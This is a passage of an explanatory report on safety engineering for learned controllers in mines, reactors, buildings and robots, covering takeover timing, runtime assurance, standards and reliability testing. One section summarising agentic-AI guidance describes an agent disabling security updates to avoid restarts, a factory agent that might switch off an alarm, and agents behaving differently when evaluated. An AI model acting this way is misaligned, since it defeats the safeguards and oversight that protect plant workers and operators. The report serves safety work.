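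There is more evidence that people are surprised by what automatic machines do. At Jimblebar, the system could move a truck's lane from one side of an excavator to the other. Bulldozer drivers who were not watching their screens then found a truck approaching through their work area. Clean-up machines around the excavators were involved in 66 of the 432 incidents involving driverless vehicles (about 15%), although not all of these began with someone being surprised.

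Automation often surprises operators because they are confused about which mode it is in. In June 2014, a driver who was calibrating an autonomous truck seems to have switched it to manual by accident. It ran up a bank of earth 15 seconds later. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched nearly 92,000 US mining injuries and near misses from 2010 to 2020 for mentions of automation. They found 76, none of which involved automated mining machines. Most involved someone who switched a device such as a door or conveyor between manual and automatic by mistake, or did not know which mode it was in. Even simple automation can therefore surprise people, and a learned controller can make this worse if its next action is hard to predict even when the operator knows its mode.

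### When is it too late to take over?

An operator can prevent harm only if there is enough time to notice the problem, understand it, correct it and wait for the correction to take effect. Written as a time budget, the condition is

t_alarm + t_diagnosis + t_correction + t_response < t_harm

where every time on the left is the length of one stage, and t_harm is the time from the controller's first wrong action to the damage.

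In an invented example, a learned controller wrongly closes a reactor's cooling valve. An alarm sounds when the temperature has risen by 10 °C, and a rise of 30 °C damages the reactor. The operator needs four minutes to find the cause and one minute to reopen the valve. The temperature keeps rising for another three minutes before the cooling takes effect. The table gives the minutes since the valve closed.

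| Event | Heating at 2 °C a minute | Heating at 4 °C a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 5 | 2.5 |
| Operator finds the cause | 9 | 6.5 |
| Operator reopens the valve | 10 | 7.5 |
| Cooling takes effect | 13 | 10.5 |
| Reactor reaches the damaging temperature | 15 | 7.5 |

The operator saves the reactor with two minutes to spare when it heats slowly, but when it heats fast, the same operator, working just as quickly, reopens the valve only as the damage occurs. Even an alarm that sounded as soon as the valve closed would not be enough, because the remaining steps would take eight minutes, half a minute too long.

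With this alarm, operators can take over successfully only if the reactor heats up by less than 2.5 °C a minute. An immediate alarm would raise the limit to 3.75 °C a minute. Above that rate, even a plant with highly skilled operators needs a protection that acts without waiting for a diagnosis.

The average time is also a poor guide to whether a takeover will work. If the diagnosis sometimes takes seven minutes instead of four, the operator will sometimes fail even with slow heating. Designers should therefore plan for the time a tired operator might need for an unfamiliar fault. Even the fastest takeover in the Nanjing training tests took nearly two minutes.

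Vehicles give operators much less time to respond. According to Maptek's *Improving underground mobile mechanised mining productivity with safety in mind* (2026), an underground truck with a driver travelling at 20 km/h needs to detect a hazard at least 80 metres away to allow for recognition, reaction, braking and a safety margin. The truck covers that distance in about 14 seconds. Many older detection systems have a range of 50 metres, which the truck covers in 9 seconds. Maptek supplies mining technology and has an interest in selling better systems, but the arithmetic is easy to check. At 40 km/h, the truck covers 80 metres in 7 seconds, and its braking distance is four times as long.

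A remote supervisor would usually need more time to respond than a driver. Mutzenich (2022), in a doctoral thesis on automated vehicles, argues that remote operators inevitably have less awareness of the situation than someone on board. A supervisor with 25 trucks must also find the right one on the screen before working out what is wrong. A remote supervisor can route trucks around a blocked road or slow them down before a storm, but cannot be relied on to stop a truck that suddenly turns towards someone.

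### Safeguard or scapegoat?

Companies often present a human in the loop, someone who can check or override an automatic system, as a safeguard, and with good reason. People noticed the driverless drill that had crossed a line of cones, and control-room staff slow trucks when roads are wet, which the trucks cannot detect. Incident databases understate this contribution because there is often nothing to report when someone prevents an accident.

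The opposing view is that the person is there mainly to take the blame. At Jimblebar, for example, controllers sometimes had to tip a truck's load into the crusher remotely after the automatic attempt had failed. They had to check a traffic light first, but some trucks tipped on red. The study classes such events as process breaches, meaning that a task did not follow the procedure, and records 31 breaches in all. Pascoe and colleagues point out that people had these tasks only because of limits in the system's design. A system that read the light could have prevented trucks from tipping on red.

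The supervisor at Wilpinjong, a trainee working under instruction, was in a similar position. The screen showed four camera views of the bulldozer that the trainee was checking for a fault, but only two small views of each of the others. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues consider it entirely understandable that the supervisor missed the coming collision, because people are very poor at watching for rare events. Reporting only that the operator failed to monitor the machine would be accurate but would not help prevent another collision.

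Assuming that a supervisor will catch mistakes can make a plant look safer than it is. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. If the supervisor catches 90% of these errors, one will get through every 100,000 hours. If the supervisor catches only 20%, one will get through every 12,500 hours, which is eight times as often. A company that has never measured how many errors its supervisors catch may assume the rate is close to 90% and leave out an automatic stop for that reason.

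Both views can be right about different workplaces. A fair test is whether another trained person, with the same screen, workload and time, would probably have prevented the harm. If so, the human was a real safeguard, and it is reasonable to ask why that safeguard failed. For example, the driver who cut in front of the truck in 2018 had a clear rule to follow and could have stopped. If another person would not have prevented the harm either, as was probably the case at Wilpinjong, the company had made someone responsible for an outcome they could not control.

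### What makes supervision effective

A supervisor most basically needs enough time, but also a manageable number of machines. At the Northparkes mine in Australia, one person could control four semi-automatic underground loaders, but the crews found this too tiring and settled on three. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also cite observations of controllers who worked for up to six hours without a break, and sometimes a whole shift, because nobody could replace them. Some had to write reports by hand on events that the software had already recorded. Cutting that paperwork would be an easy way to give them more time to watch the machines.

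Screens should make it obvious which machine needs attention, what mode it is in and what it will do next. Adding information can make these things harder to see. The Northparkes loaders originally produced many fault messages that were useful to engineers but not to operators, who had to acknowledge each one. At least once, an operator was so used to these messages that he or she did not react to a critical one. The mine then cut the number of alarms and added information that operators had asked for, such as a colour change when a loader's wheels were slipping. In separate trials of remotely controlled bulldozers, picture quality affected performance most, and reproducing the machine's motion gave no further benefit.

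Operators also need regular practice at the tasks they may have to take over. At one automated underground coal mine, miners alternate between the surface control room and the coal face, which keeps their manual skills and knowledge of the conditions up to date. Further automation will leave fewer underground jobs for them to rotate through. A simulator can replace some of that practice if it includes the automatic controller and its mistakes, which the original simulator at Nanjing did not.

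The person who notices the danger must be able to stop the machine. That person is often not the supervisor, as at Wilpinjong. After the accident, the mine gave everyone in the area a stop button to carry, which lets them stop the machine without first reaching the supervisor and explaining the problem.

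## How can a plant be designed so that a model's error does no harm?

A stop button helps only if someone notices the danger in time to press it. Designers can also assume that the model will sometimes be wrong without anyone noticing, and build the plant so that these mistakes do no harm.

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a hierarchy of control. According to the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice for driverless mining machines, measures near the top eliminate or reduce a risk more effectively than administrative rules or protective equipment. The table applies this hierarchy, strongest measure first, to a hypothetical reactor in which a learned controller operates the cooling valve.

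| Measure | At the reactor | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Dilute the mixture so that it cannot get hot enough to damage the reactor | Someone later changes the recipe |
| Keep an independent safety function | Stop the feed and open the cooling valve when a separate thermometer reaches a limit | One fault disables both the controller and the safety function |
| Limit what the model may command | Keep the valve at least 20% open, whatever the model proposes | In some conditions 20% is too little |
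| Monitor the model | Block any command that would lead to overheating | The monitor uses a false reading or a poor model of the reactor |
| Rely on procedures | Tell operators to check the temperature every ten minutes | The operator is busy, or the reactor overheats in eight minutes |

### Removing the hazard

Removing a hazard prevents the harm it could cause, whatever the model outputs. The mining code recommends keeping driverless machines apart from manned ones where possible, and considering separate roads for light vehicles. It also gives stopping work in bad weather as an example of avoiding a risk altogether. Stopping work would have prevented the collision in heavy rain at Jimblebar. If the mine at Wilpinjong had cleared its rock face only while the bulldozers were parked, the gap in their position data would have done no harm.

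Sometimes the simplest way to remove a risk is to leave out the learned component. CISA and its partners advise owners to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before choosing a newer, more complex one.

### Why the safety function must be independent

Few plants can remove every hazard, so most also need a safety function that works when the controller has failed. Suppose the learned controller makes one error a year that would overheat the reactor, and an independent shutdown system fails one time in 1,000. The reactor then overheats about once in 1,000 years. But if 2% of the controller's errors come from a false temperature reading, and the shutdown system uses the same thermometer, it won't respond to those errors, and the reactor will overheat about once in 48 years.

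In general, the expected number of accidents a year is

A = D × [c + (1 − c) × p]

where D is the number of dangerous errors a year, c the share of them whose cause also disables the safety function, and p the chance that the safety function fails for some other reason. Making the shutdown more reliable reduces only p. In the example, even a shutdown that never failed by itself would leave one accident every 50 years, because of the shared thermometer.

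The formula also shows how a learned controller can make a plant more dangerous without changing its safety function. A controller that saves fuel by running closer to the limit might need the shutdown ten times a year instead of once. Even with separate thermometers, the reactor would then overheat about once every 100 years instead of once every 1,000.

Separate sensors are not enough if the controller can change the shutdown system's settings or switch it off. CISA and its partners name bypassed safety processes as one of the main risks of adding AI to a plant. The connection should therefore run only from the shutdown system to the controller, so that the shutdown system can override the controller but cannot be altered by it.

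Engineers can calculate how often a conventional safety function will fail because they know the failure rates of its parts. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens design for an emergency stop with about 7 dangerous failures per billion hours. Its final stage is a pair of switches, either of which can cut the power on its own. This example does not establish whether a learned component could meet a comparable standard.

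### Limits on what a model may command

A limit on a model's commands is easy to build because the engineer doesn't need to understand how the model works. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a trial of learned heating control in an occupied house, where a fixed rule rejected every set-point below 17 °C. The rule protected the occupants from a set-point that was too low, but the house could still get cold if the heater broke, because the rule limited only the set-point and not the actual temperature.

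Limits on single commands can also miss dangerous combinations. The reactor may run safely with a high feed rate or a nearly closed cooling valve, but not with both. Designers can have a program replace any unsafe combination with the nearest safe one, but this is only as reliable as the program's information about which combinations are safe. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* reports a power-network case in which such a correction still left the voltage outside its limits by about 1% of the nominal value. It concludes that the correction gives no firm guarantee unless a backup method can take over.

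A fixed limit also has to suit the worst conditions. Closing the cooling valve may be sensible at 150 °C and disastrous at 175 °C. If the designers forbid it at all temperatures, they lose much of the benefit of a learned controller.

### Runtime assurance step by step

Runtime assurance limits a model's commands according to the state of the plant. Before each command takes effect, a monitor checks whether a simple, verified backup controller could still keep the plant safe afterwards.

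1. The sensors report the state of the plant, and the model proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the worst state that the plant could reach before the next check if the action went ahead.
3. It then predicts what would happen if the backup took over from that state.
4. If the backup would keep the plant within its limits, the monitor lets the action through.
5. Otherwise it blocks the action, and the backup takes over immediately.

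The monitor allows an action only if the backup could recover the plant from the resulting state. If the monitor rejects the next action, the backup can therefore still take over in time. The plant must also start in a state from which the backup can recover it.

Suppose that damage to the invented reactor begins at 180 °C. The backup opens the cooling valve fully, but the temperature keeps rising at the same rate for another three minutes before the cooling takes effect. If the monitor checks once a minute, it allows an action only when

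T + r × (1 + 3) ≤ 180

where T is the present temperature and r the rise per minute if the action goes ahead. At 168 °C, with the temperature rising by 2.5 °C a minute, the predicted peak is 178 °C and the monitor allows the action. A minute later the reactor is at 170.5 °C. One more minute of the same heating would lead to a peak of 180.5 °C, so the backup takes over, and the temperature peaks at 178 °C as predicted. A monitor that simply waited for 180 °C would have let the reactor reach 187.5 °C.

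When the reactor heats by only 1 °C a minute, the same rule lets the learned controller run it at up to 176 °C. A fixed limit would always have to be low enough for the fastest heating.

The guarantee depends on accurate sensors, a good model of the plant and a backup that works as expected. The table shows what happens if the monitor allows the action at an indicated 168 °C when one of these conditions is not met.

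| What is wrong | Predicted peak | Actual peak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 178 °C | 178 °C |
| The thermometer reads 3 °C too low | 178 °C | 181 °C |
| The reactor heats by 4 °C a minute, not 2.5 °C | 178 °C | 184 °C |
| The backup's cooling takes five minutes, not three | 178 °C | 183 °C |

In the last three cases, the monitor and the backup do what their programmers intended, and the reactor is still damaged. Designers can add a margin for each kind of error, but each margin lowers the temperature at which the monitor must take control from the model. Allowing for all three errors would lower it to 153 °C. If the plant normally runs between 150 and 160 °C, the model would rarely be in control.

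The monitor should not depend on the learned model's predictions, or one mistake could affect both. It also has to do more than check that each action is permitted. In the simulated chemical plant where a language model misdiagnosed a disturbance, the plant tripped even though the checker had passed every action.

### How far must a robot stay from a person?

For a robot near people, similar reasoning gives a minimum distance. The robot must start to stop while there is still enough room for it to come to rest before the person reaches it. If both move at constant speed until the robot brakes, the protective separation distance is

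S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + m

where:

- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches the robot;
- v_r is the speed at which the robot approaches the person;
- t_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes within the distance until the robot starts to brake;
- t_s is the stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill;
- d_s is the distance the robot travels while braking;
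- m is a margin for errors in measured positions and for a hand that reaches out ahead of the body.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds, travelling 0.15 metres as it brakes. The person covers 0.64 metres in the 0.4 seconds before the robot stops, and the robot covers 0.1 metres before it brakes. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the total is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres.

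Now suppose the robot detects people with a larger neural network that takes 0.2 seconds longer. The person and robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, so the delay adds 0.52 metres to the required distance, raising it to 1.61 metres. If the engineers kept the old distance, the delay would use up the whole margin and leave the robot 0.32 metres short. A more accurate detector can therefore make a robot more dangerous if it is slower and nobody recalculates the distance. The calculation does not protect a person whom the detector misses altogether.

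Ding and colleagues explain that the walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, a standard for positioning protective equipment, and that the standard uses 2 m/s for a reaching hand. At 2 m/s, the first distance becomes 1.25 metres. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, defines separation distance for the first time. The 2025 edition also partly incorporates ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work alongside people.

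### A learned controller for cooling buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-documented deployments of a learned controller. DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building-management systems, used reinforcement learning to control chiller plants, which produce cold water for air conditioning. The plants were at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

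Every five minutes the system received 50 measurements and chose a combination of 12 set-points and on-off commands. Its reward increased as the plant used less energy. The commands had to obey 59 constraints at all times. Another 24 constraints applied to measurements, such as temperatures and flows, which the system could only predict.

At each step the program generated 100,000 combinations that obeyed the constraints on commands. Several neural networks then predicted the energy use and the future measurements for each combination. For a measurement with an upper limit, the program kept the combination only if

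μ + α × σ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ the spread between their predictions, α a setting for caution and u the limit. Because the networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar actions, the program avoids these as well as the actions it expects to break a limit.

The filter resembles runtime assurance, but it relies on learned predictions, so Luo and colleagues say that the measurements will stay within their limits if the prediction model is correct. The stronger safeguards were outside the learned system. The building's management system checked each action and could change it before it reached the equipment. Engineers had also modified the management system so that it could switch safely between the learned controller and its ordinary rules.

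The learned controller and the ordinary rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded the first two hours after every switch and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other building. These savings are convincing, partly because engineers had tuned the ordinary rules before the trial. It also stayed within most of the measurement limits about as often as the ordinary rules did.

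The trials provide less evidence about accidents. The controllers alternated, so the learned one was in charge for only about three months in total, which is too short to reveal a failure that happens once in several years. The researchers also could not test how much each of their precautions had contributed, because each comparison would have needed another long trial.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the project as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. Nobody seems to have reported publicly whether either building still uses the system. The survey also does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may be predictive control. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) calls it reinforcement learning, and Luo and colleagues say its algorithm is similar to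 theirs. The label would matter little in an accident investigation, because the controller would probably use a learned model to predict the effects of its actions either way.

### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop on a fixed machine usually cuts the power. The machine brakes or coasts to a standstill and stays safe without more energy or computation. A walking humanoid robot falls over if its power is cut. Ding and colleagues point out that its safe state is therefore to stand still and keep balancing, which requires working motors, sensors and software.

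Ding and colleagues studied this problem by having a Unitree G1, the same model as in the kicking video, carry small cubes between two workstations. A light curtain monitored the open side of the cell. If someone crossed it, a safety controller sent a stop command to the robot by radio, and the robot's balancing program had to bring it to a standstill. Engineers can calculate failure rates for the light curtain and the safety controller, but not for the balancing program, which is proprietary and runs on an ordinary computer. The researchers therefore present their work as a feasibility study and do not claim that the whole system meets a safety standard.

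The balancing program can fail to stop the robot safely even if it receives the command. Stopping too abruptly can make the robot fall. If the robot has one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step before it stops. A software fault or a push can also make it fall after it has stopped.

These difficulties make the stop slow. The robot itself needed between 0.3 and 1 second, and Ding and colleagues put the longest total response at about 1.1 seconds. ISO 13855 gives the distance for a light curtain as

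S = K × T + C

where K is the person's speed, T the total response time and C an allowance for how far a hand can pass through the curtain before it reacts. For a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres. With K at 1.6 m/s, the distance is about 1.9 metres, more than the shorter side of the 3 by 1.5 metre cell. The engineers also have to add the distance the robot can walk towards the curtain.

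Even this may be too short, because the figure of 1.1 seconds seems to assume that the radio message takes at most 39 milliseconds, but the system waits up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. Using the longer delay raises the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. The researchers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot stopped upright every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7% chance of staying upright in all 12 trials.

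Ding and colleagues also describe a learned monitor that predicts whether a humanoid robot can still stop safely, and starts a backup controller before it no longer can. This is a form of runtime assurance, but the monitor only gives a probability and doesn't guarantee a safe stop. Until there is better evidence, a simpler protection is to keep people farther away than the robot can reach when it falls.

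Many process plants cannot safely be switched off all at once. If a shutdown cut all power to a reactor, the stirrer and the coolant pump would stop while the reaction continued to release heat. A controlled shutdown stops the feed but keeps the stirrer and coolant running until the reaction has died down. Designers can fit springs that close the feed valve and open the cooling valve if the power fails, but the pump still needs an emergency power supply. A hot rotary kiln has to keep turning slowly as it cools, or its shell may bend. For such plants, the backup controller that takes over from the model in a runtime-assurance design must be able to complete the whole shutdown, which may take hours.

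A stopped machine must also not restart by itself. In the humanoid's cell, the robot cannot move again until someone has cleared the area and acknowledged the stop on a screen. Ding and colleagues note that emergency-stop standards forbid automatic restarts. No such requirement applied when driverless trucks stopped and then moved off in 2019 as operators were about to board, or when another stopped and then hit an excavator at Goonyella.

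### Giving a model authority in stages

Engineers can limit the harm from unforeseen faults by giving a new model control gradually. CISA and its partners recommend testing first in quick, simple trials on separate equipment, then on more realistic systems that include real control hardware, and only then in the working plant. In the plant, the model can first run without control of the equipment, as in an advisory trial.

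| Stage | What the model may do | Faults it can reveal | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Control a simulated plant | Bad responses to faults that the simulator includes | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| No authority | Receive live data and record its proposals | Wrong units, late data, implausible commands | How the plant responds to its actions |
| Limited authority | Change a few set-points within narrow limits | Harmful feedback, wear, confusion among operators | Conditions that do not occur during the trial |
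| Full planned authority | Control everything it was built to control | Problems that appear only over the whole working range | Very rare events, which may take years to occur |

Some faults need a test designed to find them. Before the cooling trials, Luo and colleagues found that their networks often predicted energy use from the state of the plant alone, ignoring the proposed commands. Under the ordinary rules, many settings had stayed the same throughout the records, so the networks could predict well without learning what those settings did. The average prediction error did not reveal this, so the researchers changed one command at a time, for example raising a chiller's temperature set-point by half a degree Fahrenheit, and compared the predicted effect with the one engineers expected.

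It also helps if the model starts with familiar actions. In the heating trial, the new controller first imitated the old one and then improved gradually, so it did not have to try random actions in an occupied house.

The Western Australian code recommends commissioning driverless machines in a separate area, recording which version of the system passed each test, and following a formal process for unresolved defects. It also calls for acceptance tests after a change to the design or configuration. Retraining a learned component should count as such a change.

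No practical trial is long enough to rule out rare errors. If a model makes no dangerous error in three months, its true rate could still be about one a month, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of making none in that time. Staged deployment is a good way to find common faults before they can do much damage, but the independent safety function still has to deal with the rare ones.

### Official guidance

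The guidance from CISA and its partners, published in December 2025, is the most directly relevant to industrial plants, but it is voluntary. It recommends that owners:

- list every AI component and everything that relies on it;
- record the inputs and outputs of each component;
- decide in advance how poor a component's performance must be before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control;
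- plan how to bypass or replace the component if it fails;
- require suppliers to disclose AI features and let the plant's operators switch them off.

The records of inputs and outputs would also help accident investigators. The agencies acknowledge that most international technical standards for AI are written for office and business systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants.

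*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents (systems that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks) only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also advises never giving them broad access to critical systems. In one of its examples, an agent that has to keep a computer system running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Similar reward hacking in a factory might lead an agent to disable an alarm that keeps stopping the line.

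The guidance also warns that agents may behave differently while someone is evaluating them. Staged tests are therefore less reliable, since an agent that behaves well in a simulation may not do so in the plant. This makes limits that the agent cannot change more important than they would be for a simpler model.

In a summary of the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends introducing agents step by step and strictly controlling what they can access. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the guidance calls for human approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, and for prioritizing reversibility and containment over efficiency. After an agent took an unintended action, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in August that a person should review and approve what agents do.

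These documents are mainly about office and business computing, where a person can often take a few minutes to approve an action. In a plant, human approval works for slow decisions, such as setting next week's maintenance schedule, but not for moving a valve that has to respond within seconds.

The newest official document on the subject found for this report is a US National Security Agency sheet on industrial control systems for national security and defence. It is mainly about attackers. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the sheet recommends continuously verifying every user, device and communication. These checks could also contain an accident, because a controller that accepts commands only from approved sources will reject one from a faulty agent that lacks permission.

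CISA and its partners suggest applying this principle by sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent connection back into it. A language model could then analyse a copy of the plant's data and suggest a new set-point to an operator, but it could not make the change itself.

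## Can a learned model be trusted with a safety function?

An independent safety function lets engineers tolerate a controller that is sometimes wrong. That protection is missing when the learned model is itself the safety function. For example, if a learned detector that should stop a machine misses a person in its path, the machine keeps moving. A plant can accept such a system only if someone can show that it fails less often than the safety function is allowed to.

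### How engineers set the target

Safety engineers aim for a tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given setting, rather than zero risk. They combine how often a harm would occur with how severe it would be, and compare the result with that level. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, describe this process in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

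Suppose a reactor without protection would overheat dangerously once in ten years, and its owner will accept one such accident in 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown must then fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, sorts reliability targets for safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL). If a plant needs a function no more than about once a year, the target limits the chance that the function fails when needed. If the plant needs it more often, the target limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

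| Level | Chance of failure each time | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The reactor's shutdown falls under SIL 2. A higher level usually requires more redundancy, more rigorous testing and stricter limits on design and operation. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights could need SIL 1 and an airliner's flight controls SIL 4.

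### Why the usual methods fit learned models poorly

A relay or a valve fails at random as it ages. Engineers can calculate how often a system of such parts will fail, and add a second relay if that rate is too high.

Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and recur whenever that cause is present. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures removes them, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469. Standards therefore prescribe a development process for safety software, in which engineers write down each requirement, trace it to the code that fulfils it, and test that code.

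A trained model's errors are systematic too, but this way of preventing them is hard to apply. TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives several reasons.

A learned model has no written specification of its behaviour. In a person detector, the training images take the place of one. An engineer can point to the line of code that stops a robot when a gate opens, but nobody can point to the parameters that detect a kneeling person.

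Engineers also cannot fix hazards one at a time. Adding images of kneeling people to the training data may change how the detector responds to standing people, so after fixing one hazard, engineers have to test for all the others again.

Test coverage is also less informative for neural networks. An ordinary program has branches, and engineers can check that their tests run each one. Many neural networks perform the same sequence of calculations for every image, so a single test can run every line of code and still reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image.

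Redundancy also helps less with networks than with relays, because two copies of a network will miss the same person in the same image, while two relays rarely fail on the same day. Training the second network separately only partly solves this. If both networks learn from the same images, both may fail to recognise a posture that those images leave out.

### How many hours without a failure are enough?

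If engineers cannot show that a model is reliable from the way they built it, they can try to measure its reliability. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is

e^(−λn)

To be 95% confident, engineers rule out every rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives

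λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Three hundred hours without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below one per 100 hours. The table applies the formula to the upper limit for each safety integrity level.

| Level | Rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
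| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,200 years | 34 years |

Even a good system can fail such a test. A system that truly averages one failure in two million hours, half the SIL 2 limit, has only a 22% chance of running three million hours without a failure. A system with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. A single failure raises the number of hours needed from 3 million to about 4.7 million, but it does not prove that the system is too dangerous.

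Functions that a plant rarely needs are easier to test, because engineers can stage the events that trigger them. The formula then applies to events instead of hours, and 3,000 successes in a row, which may take a few weeks to collect, show that the chance of failure per event is probably below one in 1,000.

Staging events helps less when the real ones are frequent. If people enter a robot cell ten times a day and the detector is allowed to miss someone at most once in a million hours, it can miss only about one entry in 417,000. Engineers would need to stage 1.25 million entries without a miss to show that it meets this limit.

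### What makes a clean record weaker than it looks

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose that 30 volunteers each walk into a robot cell 100 times, and the detector spots them every time. If those 3,000 tests were independent, the chance of a miss would probably be below 0.1%. But if the result depends entirely on a person's build and clothing, each volunteer's other 99 walks add no information. The engineers have then run only 30 independent tests, and the chance of missing the next person could be nearly 10%.

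Running many machines at once creates a similar problem. A trial on 1,000 machines from May to September collects three million hours, as many as one machine would collect in 342 years, but includes no winter. If low winter sun blinds the cameras, all 1,000 detectors could fail in the same week.

The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trial. Suppose that the air was dusty for 1% of the three million hours. Those 30,000 hours show only that the failure rate in dust is probably below one in 10,000 hours. If the owner moves the machines to a plant that is dusty 20% of the time, the overall rate could be as high as one in 50,000 hours, 20 times the SIL 2 limit. A distribution shift can therefore invalidate the result even if the model stays the same.

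Retraining produces a different model, and its operating record starts at zero unless engineers can show that the old tests still apply. If a company retrains its detector every month and runs it on 1,000 machines, each version accumulates about 730,000 hours. Even if a version has no failures in that time, engineers can conclude only that its failure rate is below about one per 240,000 hours. No version will run long enough for engineers to show from its record alone that it meets the SIL 2 limit, however many years the company continues.

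If a detector misses a person while the robot arm is parked, there is no accident and nobody will record the failure. An operating history without accidents is therefore weaker evidence that the detector works than a test in which engineers know when a person was there.

### TR 5469 sorts uses by role and by method

Testing alone is rarely enough, so the model's role and the other available evidence also matter. TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by both, and its usage levels describe the AI's role. The examples in the table are illustrative, except the one for level C, which follows an example in TR 5469.

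| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | It runs in a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A camera model that stops a robot |
| A2 | It runs in a safety-related system but cannot make such decisions | A model that checks a shutdown system's sensors for faults |
| B1 | Engineers use it only during development, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A tool that drafts shutdown logic |
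| B2 | Engineers use it only during development, and the resulting function cannot make such decisions | A tool that helps to design a display |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the plant needs its shutdown system |
| D | It is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two | A maintenance model on an isolated computer |

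The other scale classifies technology by how fully it can meet existing functional safety standards. Engineers can fully develop and review Class I technology under those standards. They cannot do so for Class II, but additional methods can compensate. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

One product can contain components of several classes. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the software libraries that run a neural network are an example of Class I, while the trained network is more likely to belong to Class II or III. If engineers can analyse and verify the parameters of a simple fitted model, as they might with a linear model of a distillation column, they can treat the model as Class I.

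Combining the two scales gives a rough rule. Existing methods are enough for anything in Class I or at level D. Class II technology at levels A to C must meet additional requirements. For Class III technology at those levels, TR 5469 identifies no adequate approach. Models that keep learning while they run are acceptable only at level D.

The rule is sensible, but it leaves engineers with the hardest decision, which is whether additional methods can reduce a person detector's risk enough. The plant's owner wanted to find out the same thing. If the methods can, the detector is in Class II; otherwise it is in Class III.

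Levels C and D can also be hard to tell apart. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a learned system for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. If hydrogen leaks, the system estimates the size of the leak from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators can then act before the gas is concentrated enough to burn, the point at which a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves automatically.

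Flehmig and colleagues assign their system to level D because the shutdown is independent of it, but level C seems the better fit. The system is meant to make shutdowns less frequent, and TR 5469 gives a change in how often a plant needs its safety system as an example of level C. A forecast that wrongly reassured the operators could make shutdowns more frequent instead. The forecast and the shutdown also use the same sensor readings, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both. In favor of level D, the shutdown would still work if only the forecast were wrong.

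### The successor is still a draft

TR 5469 gives guidance but no requirements that a product could pass or fail. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to provide them. A joint group of specialists in AI and functional safety is writing the series, according to ISO/IEC's project description. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples.

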